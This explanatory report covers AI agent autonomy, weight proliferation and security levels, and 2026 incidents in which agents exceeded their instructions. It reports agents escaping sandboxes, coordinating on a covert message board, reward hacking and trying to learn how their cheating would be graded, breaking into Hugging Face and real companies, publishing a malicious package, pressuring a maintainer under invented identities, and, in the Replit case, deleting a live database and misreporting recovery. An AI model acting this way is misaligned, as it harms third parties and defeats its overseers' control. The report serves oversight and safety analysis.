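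Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring and otherwise operating software, where a mistake can reach customers directly, grew from 14% to 21%.

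Both studies of Claude Code sessions cover interactive use, with a person at the keyboard. The June study acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and the longest unsupervised runs are most likely to occur there. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, building a complete workplace chat application. This is a claim about what is possible and does not show how often customers allow such long runs.

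### How many agents run at once

In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at the same time on one of its internal platforms. Such a count depends on what qualifies as an agent. A harness may split one request among several helpers, and some agents may be idle while they wait for a program to finish. A large number of agents also doesn't mean any of them has much autonomy.

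The number of agents running at once changes what supervision is possible. Suppose each of 30,000 agents takes one action a minute, and a person can check one action every ten seconds. One person can then keep up with six agents, and checking everything would take 5,000 people at any moment. No company will do that, so at this scale people can review only a sample or the actions an automated monitor flags. Shorter runs wouldn't help much if the number of agents kept growing.

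There is little independent evidence on how many agents are in use. Anthropic's June study notes that the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. This confirms that use is spreading, but a project counts the same whether one agent worked on it or a hundred did. Companies that use agents can also keep their own records. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, combines activity logs from Claude Code with productivity data from GitHub, and counts a turn as everything the agent does between two human inputs.

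### What a company's own figures can establish

Anthropic's data are good evidence that some turns last more than 45 minutes and that many experienced users turn off step-by-step approval. Only the developer has logs on this scale. Because it measured one product in the same way for months, the changes over that period are also informative.

The data can't show industry-wide rates, since other developers' customers may use agents quite differently. Much of the sorting also depends on Claude's reading of the records, which privacy rules prevent Anthropic's staff from inspecting by hand. Nor can the company see everything its customers build. A human may later review an API call that looks unsupervised, and an apparent financial trade may be part of a test.

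Employees' impressions are even weaker evidence. In August 2026, METR began an 11-week examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR itself estimated that AI sped up progress on well-defined tasks by a factor of about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Staff also told METR that AI still contributed to research mainly as an assistant rather than fully autonomously, though there were signs that this would soon change.

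Outside readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that access to such evidence is at the company's discretion. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. With the right logs, the staff could make their own count of the agents and of how many had a person watching, but Anthropic would still decide how long they could stay.

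## What proliferation means and what protecting weights achieves

Proliferation is the spread of a model, or of its capabilities, to more holders. It changes who can run the model, whereas task length, running time and the number of agents describe what the model does for whoever runs it. Protecting the weights blocks only some of the ways proliferation can happen.

### How models and capabilities spread

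The most obvious route to proliferation is theft, in which someone copies the weights without permission. The thief may be an outside hacker, or an employee or supplier with access, and in principle an AI agent could copy the weights itself. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

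A developer can also publish the weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. An open release usually reaches far more people than a theft, since a thief may have reasons to keep the copy private.

Someone can imitate a model without a copy of its weights. The imitator sends the model many requests through an ordinary account, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Engineers call this distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The new model has different weights and may have only some of the original's abilities, but its owner avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

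It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has distilled another company's model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. GPT-5.5 had been public for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, so any imitation of it probably came late in training.

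Finally, a follower can develop a similar model independently. This increases the number of holders even though the first developer passes nothing to the second, except perhaps published research and the knowledge that such a model is possible. The follower can also need much less computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high on Epoch's general index. The comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to Moonshot's own improvements and how much to any learning from other models' outputs.

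Renting out access to a model lets more people use it without giving them copies, because only the developer holds the weights. Some customers may misuse the model, but the developer can see their requests and close their accounts. In a report on AI-run cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect that attackers will be able to rent expert hacking ability by the hour, but they worry more about attackers who run an open model on private machines, where no provider can monitor them or cut off their access.

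### Why copies are hard to control

Once the weights are on a public download site, the developer can ask the site to remove them, but people who have already downloaded copies can keep them and pass them on. Neither the developer nor a government can undo an open release or a widely shared leak.

Safeguards also lose much of their effect once the weights leave the developer's control. Some, such as programs that scan requests for signs of misuse, run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who holds the weights can reverse this with further training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open models.

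The developer also loses the ability to respond to misuse. If the developer of a hosted model finds that a customer is using it to break into hospitals, it can ban the customer, improve its safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw the model. If the attacker has downloaded the model, the developer would probably never find out, and it couldn't do any of these things if it did.

The more actors hold a model's weights, the more likely it is that one of them causes serious harm. If each of 1,000 holders independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) adds that safety practices become harder to coordinate as more actors reach the frontier. It also raises the more speculative possibility that a stolen model capable of AI research could keep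 improving after the theft and become dangerous only months or years later.

Proliferation and the protection of weights matter only if the model can do something dangerous. RAND therefore leaves out models whose weights aren't critical to secure, and it treats the decision to publish a model as depending on whether that model's risks justify controlling access to it.

### The case for open release

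Open release has benefits. The invoicing company could run an open-weight coding agent on its own servers, so its code and customـers' records never reach an AI provider. It could adapt the model to its own software and keep using the same version for years, whereas a provider can change or retire a hosted model. AISI lists these advantages and adds that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, requires access to weights.

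Open models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's comparison of long hacking exercises at advertised prices, a run that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. The lower cost could determine whether a small company tests its own defences at all, but it helps criminals equally.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that proliferation can strengthen defences against misuse, spread the benefits of AI and reduce the concentration of power. Reducing the concentration of power is probably the hardest of these to achieve any other way. If three or four companies hold all the capable models, everyone else depends on their prices, judgment and continued goodwill. A government that distrusts those companies, or the country they are in, has a good reason to want its own weights.

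The crux is whether a given capability helps defenders more than attackers once both have it, and Clymer and colleagues are uncertain about that. They recommend caution with models that could rapidly improve to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, until someone has shown that society can withstand the attacks such models would enable. Many models could still be released openly, because most don't have capabilities that would justify withholding them, and most of the benefits above don't require the very latest model. The decision is harder when the same skill, such as finding flaws in software, is both the main benefit and the main danger.

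### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a shared way to discuss the theft of model weights. It focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and can run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the structure of its layers) but might be able to infer it from the weights.

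The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and uses the experts' answers to estimate how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection needed against one class. If criminal syndicates could plausibly carry out an attack but amateurs couldn't, the defence against it belongs at the level designed to stop syndicates.

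| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Access controls, multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
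| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, a narrow software interface to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware |

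Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. SL4 includes confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a strong attacker will get through some of them.

The hardware limit on output rate at SL4 relies on the weights being very large. If they fill two terabytes and the hardware caps output at one megabyte per second, stealing them takes about 23 days of uninterrupted copying. At ten kilobytes per second, it takes more than six years. A research team might manage with the slower rate, but a service that sends text to millions of customers could not. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether developers could impose such limits without severely harming legitimate use.

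Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer might have excellent encryption and still have its weights stolen because a researcher left a second copy on a less secure machine. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2, but much less on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. So the levels are an informed estimate of what works, and nobody has tested an SL5 system against the attackers it is meant to stop.

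### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's levels are now widely used, but developers don't publish which level they have reached. The best available estimate comes from *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. He or she acknowledged that none of this was public. If this is right, most of them can keep out ordinary criminals and are getting better at preventing theft by their own employees, but a leading intelligence agency could probably still steal their weights.

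A task force founded in March 2025 is working on the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its preliminary draft, was published in March 2026 with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to. The draft describes the strongest attack as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion.

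Its plan is to put training, research and internal use on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights sit in smaller enclosures that run only approved code and physically limit outgoing data. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it very difficult to train one model across several distant data centres, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

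The draft starts with buildings and chips because these take years to change. Current AI chips also fall short in several ways. For example, some of the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware.

Serving customers from such a network would be difficult, since customers are outside it. The draft is mainly meant for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research and that may earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access. RAND's 2024 conclusion probably holds for a developer that still depends on customers, and such a developer would need new hardware to combine SL5 with a public service. Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. In a later report on security governance, RAND notes that competition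 and inconsistent practices raise doubts about whether self-regulation is enough.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Even if nobody steals a frontier model, others may publish a similar one before long. Analysts measure this lag as the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as well.

Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Its page of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a separate index for hacking. CAISI (2026) uses its own tests in five domains, and AISI has measured only hacking skills.

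| Date of result | Source | What was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | Best open models 4 months behind on average since January |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 similar to a model released 6 months earlier |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Recent open models 4 to 7 months behind |
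| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 at the level of the closed frontier 6 to 7 months earlier |

AISI's range reflects two kinds of test. On a set of 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In the second kind of test, models attack simulated networks from start to finish. One of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company.

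The estimated lag depends heavily on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind across its five domains, while AISI put the same model five months behind on separate hacking tasks. Estimates are uncertain even within a single index. Epoch's score for Kimi K2.5 is 148, with an interval from 145 to almost 155, which includes the scores of models released many months apart. Developers can also tune their models for well-known tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in practical work. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

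It isn't clear that the gap is closing either. AISI's range for hacking narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general capability rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026.

yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* explains that the lag also looks backwards: it measures how long ago a closed model had the open model's current ability, not the distance to today's frontier. On the index used there, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model already scored 60. These figures don't show how long an open model would take to reach 60. Two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI likewise cautions that its results don't predict when open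 models will repeat those jumps.

### What a few months' delay is worth

If the lag stays near four to seven months, keeping a frontier model closed delays the spread of its capabilities by about that long. AISI regards this delay as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without the same safeguards. A few months is enough for the invoicing company to update its software and change its passwords, but it may not be enough for a hospital to replace an old system that no longer gets security updates.

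Organisations that take weeks to install updates have even less time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users received them. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

Developers of open models can add some delay themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety and security controls. Two weeks is short compared with the existing lag, and anyone with the weights can later remove many such controls. The delay is still better than none, particularly if Z.ai used the time to warn the makers of vulnerable software.

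The delay is also longer for individuals than for companies and well-funded groups, because the largest open models need expensive servers to run properly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A policy that works for six months against organised criminals might therefore work for a year against individuals.

Weight security helps preserve the delay because a thief who steals a model's weights eliminates the lag entirely. The average gap Epoch AI measured in 2026 was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a state that stole the latest model could gain an improvement of that size months early. That is a strong reason to protect the weights of the most dangerous models, even if a published equivalent is likely to follow. But the delay helps only if defenders use it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues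 treat delay as one layer of defence, alongside strengthening targets, detecting attacks and disrupting attackers.

### What perfect weight security would and would not prevent

Suppose a developer protected its weights so well that no person or program could ever make an unauthorised copy. This would prevent:

- hackers, spies and employees from taking the model and running it elsewhere;
- thieves from removing the safeguards on a stolen copy, or training it further;
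- competitors and governments from avoiding the cost of training by stealing the result;
- an agent from copying its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control.

It would not prevent:

- the developer, or any other developer, from publishing weights on purpose;
- an imitator from training another model on the protected model's outputs;
- followers from building an equally capable model, perhaps with research ideas that an employee carried out in their head;
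- a customer from misusing the model through a rented account;
- an intruder from tampering with the weights where they are, or shutting down the servers that run them;
- an agent from deleting a customer database, leaking a password or breaking into another company's computers while its weights stay where they are.

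## Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computers, though neither developer had asked them to. Three US agencies published a definition in October, after a summer of disclosures about such incidents.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set to restrict the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The AI system is the source of the incident, not its target, and the incident may harm the operator, a third party or nobody.

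An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Suppose a criminal hides text in a customer's email that leads an invoicing company's agent to send out private records. The agencies treat this action as instructed, because the criminal directed it through prompt injection. If the agent empties the live database while fixing a rounding error, the action is uninstructed because nobody told it to do that. The event can qualify even if the company never wrote down a rule about the database, because the definition also covers implicit policies.

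A control incident can happen in training, testing or everyday use, and it doesn't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

Near-misses are a separate category of events that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be the coding agent finding the database key and trying it after it had expired. The company would lose nothing, but it would learn that its agent tries keys it finds. The boundaries of both categories are unclear because the agencies don't specify how large an action must be to count as "significant". They also leave severity scores to future work. A count of "incidents" is therefore hard to interpret without an explanation of what was included.

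### OpenAI's hacking test

The largest case began with a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a software flaw, which the agent has to turn into a working attack on a target machine. To prove the attack worked, the agent retrieves secret data, called a flag, from the target.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running this test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and on an internal research model that it never meant to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, to measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox to contain them. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI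 ran inside its research network.

Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's developers couldn't always tell whether a flaw was exploitable, and no model has solved 198 of the tasks. So OpenAI had given very persistent agents work they could not finish and a shared piece of software they could probe while trying.

### Two months of warnings

The first signs appeared on 8 May, during a training run, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files stored online. It couldn't reach them, so it tried unsuccessfully to get out through the package store. On 12 May an agent that needed a protein database left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they gradually came to use the store as a message board.

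By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden connections around that time. On 26 May, agents in separate research found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository on the site.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents continued until their traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July. This time the responders found the unauthorised account, took the store down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and resumed its hacking tests on 7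 July.

Under the agencies' later definition, the failed attempt of 8 May looks like a near-miss. The takeover of the store in June was surely a control incident, even though no outsider was harmed. OpenAI had fixed one flaw but had not changed the models' tendency to look for flaws, and agents reached the internet again the day after testing resumed. OpenAI reports that the leaders of its incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. It concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

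### Three days inside Hugging Face

The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package store. They collected credentials that others had left exposed and used them, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to gain steadily more access.

The best account of how many agents took part is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 used a new message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents used the board.

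That small share was well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to other agents. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others. He and his colleagues attribute roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private data along with credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its messaging platform. They went from running code on a single server to having administrative access across several clusters in less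 than 13 hours.

The agents also drafted a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never became part of the software. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents had used an application on Modal, a cloud computing service, as a base for the attack, and Modal has confirmed that its platform remained intact. Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood did not examine the extent of the damage, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

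OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it ended. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026). The next day OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July OpenAI was alerted to a different break-in, in which agents had gained administrator rights over part of its own research infrastructure. While investigating this on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had replaced after the attack. OpenAI made its findings public on 21 July.

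### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in a way the task's designers did not intend. It says the agents were trying to find the solutions online instead of working them out, and that three conditions made this worse: impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments.

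There is good evidence that the impossible tasks played a role. Tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

METR gives a different motive for the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they already had the answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They then spent most of their effort making a cheat look legitimate, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

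In both accounts the agents were trying to cheat, but the accounts suggest different remedies. Keeping answers off the internet can help if agents break in to steal them, but it would have done little against agents that already had the answers and wanted to know how they would be graded. METR's account has more direct support because it draws on the agents' recorded reasoning. But its three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

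In the transcripts, METR also found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, which rules out the explanation that the agents didn't know they were out of bounds. OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that they learned this behaviour in training. One agent, for example, had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got the original through a flaw in the setup, copied it and received full reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

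OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to accept in full the company's description of the incident as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events. A break-in on the scale of the Hugging Face attack may well be rare, but the behaviour that led to it was not. Agents had been trying to get past their restrictions since May, in unrelated pieces of work, and on 19 July a different internal model used leftovers from the earlier intrusions to regain control of the package store.

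### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, Anthropic had asked Claude to capture a flag in a fictional scenario and told Claude it had no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

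The ratio is about one run in 23,500. The chance that Claude will attack a real company when it can could be higher, because most of the reviewed runs may never have offered a real target. The search also missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

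The models behaved quite differently from one another:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper that reviews the year's incidents, puts the mistake neatly: the model treated reachability as authorisation.
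- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

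By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so a victim could have gone months without knowing.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developer intends). Claude had written that it was in a simulation, and the company largely accepted that Claude believed this. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic revised its view and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

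The new evidence came mostly from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model partway through the recorded run, changed the information available to it, and checked whether it acted differently. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, it acknowledged more readily that real harm was possible, but it stopped taking offensive actions only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's good behaviour was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

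Although Anthropic had told the models to attack something, their behaviour can still be called uninstructed, because an exercise about a fictional company implicitly excludes real ones. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have prevented the incidents. But the agencies list the exploitation of a human misconfiguration among their examples of control incidents. Claude could reach real companies because Anthropic's connection was open, but that doesn't excuse a model that took a company's data knowing the company was real.

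Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four cases. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one.

### A government institute's test reaches real people

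The UK AI Security Institute reports that from 25 to 28 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions it counted, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose hacking safeguards were off, took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. Scientific American reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and pressured one of the maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused. In a technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute says that the attempts failed and, to the best of its knowledge, caused no real-world harm. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

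Unlike Anthropic's runs, these had internet access by design, so using the connection was not a breakout. The agents exceeded the scope of the exercise, but according to the security company Red Sky Alliance, nothing escaped the institute's sandbox. Red Sky Alliance also relays the institute's warning that 19 is a count of actions, not a rate. The runs covered several models, and one run could contribute several actions. Even so, 10 runs out of 122 is a lot for a test whose designers hadn't expected anything this severe.

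Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as the institute, and that some attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) says that Google and Meta have also reported agents going rogue.

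### Siren, a test of temptation

All these cases are limited as evidence because the agents had been told to hack, in an environment with conflicting cues about what was real. Anthropic built a test called Siren to learn how agents behave on more ordinary work, and published the results on 24 November.

Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes Siren, a set of more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, each with a deliberate hole that is easy to find. The agent gets a routine system administration job, which it sometimes can't finish without leaving the sandbox. Outside is something useful, such as a credential or an important file. The instructions may tell the agent to be thorough or to hurry, but they never permit it to leave. A second sandbox surrounds the first, so nothing reaches the real internet.

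Anthropic measured whether a model looked outside its workspace or tried to, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Separating these is sensible because looking at a file outside the workspace is far less serious than logging in with a stolen password.

The four newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, looked or tried to look outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios and clearly misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6%. The misuse rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI incident. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but it doesn't think this fully explains the result for Mythos 5.2.

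Anthropic then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions. Among other things, the rules forbid using credentials that don't belong to the task and require the agent to stop and report when it lacks something it needs. Attempts to get outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96%, depending on the model. In the announcement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic puts the remaining rate for recent models at about 2% or less.

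Mythos 5 was much harder to restrain. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that it still went out of bounds in nearly a quarter of scenarios even when given written rules. Since the rules had cut its rate by at least 68%, it must have done so in roughly three-quarters of scenarios or more without them. Written rules take little effort to write and are clearly worth having, but how well they work depends on the model.

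A tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and a filter that checked commands before they ran also helped. With all the measures together, five of the six models never clearly misused the bait, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of scenarios, according to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*. Two models completed about 9% fewer tasks as a result. A business would notice that drop, but it seems acceptable for an agent with access to anything important.

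Siren's results are hard to interpret because the models often suspected a test. The newest models mentioned the possibility in 43 to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The newest models also behaved best, and Anthropic can't tell whether they held back because they suspected a test. In a hacking exercise, however, a model may treat the belief that its environment is simulated as a reason to proceed. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and the two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated.

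Anthropic also warns that Siren's rates don't estimate how often such behavior occurs in real use, because it built the scenarios to tempt the models and left out the safeguards that protect its products. Comparisons between models are more useful than the rates themselves. The large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors on the same scenarios is good evidence that the tendency to cross boundaries varies from model to model and that a developer can reduce it.

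### Accidents with deployed agents

Developers argue that their customers are much safer than these tests suggest. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its research models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it added the harness and instructions from its products. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the filter in its coding product would have blocked two of them. The companies ran these tests themselves, on incidents they already knew about. It is believable that the safeguards reduce the risk, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave some risk for a company whose customers run agents all day.

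Some publicly reported accidents involve ordinary deployed agents. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

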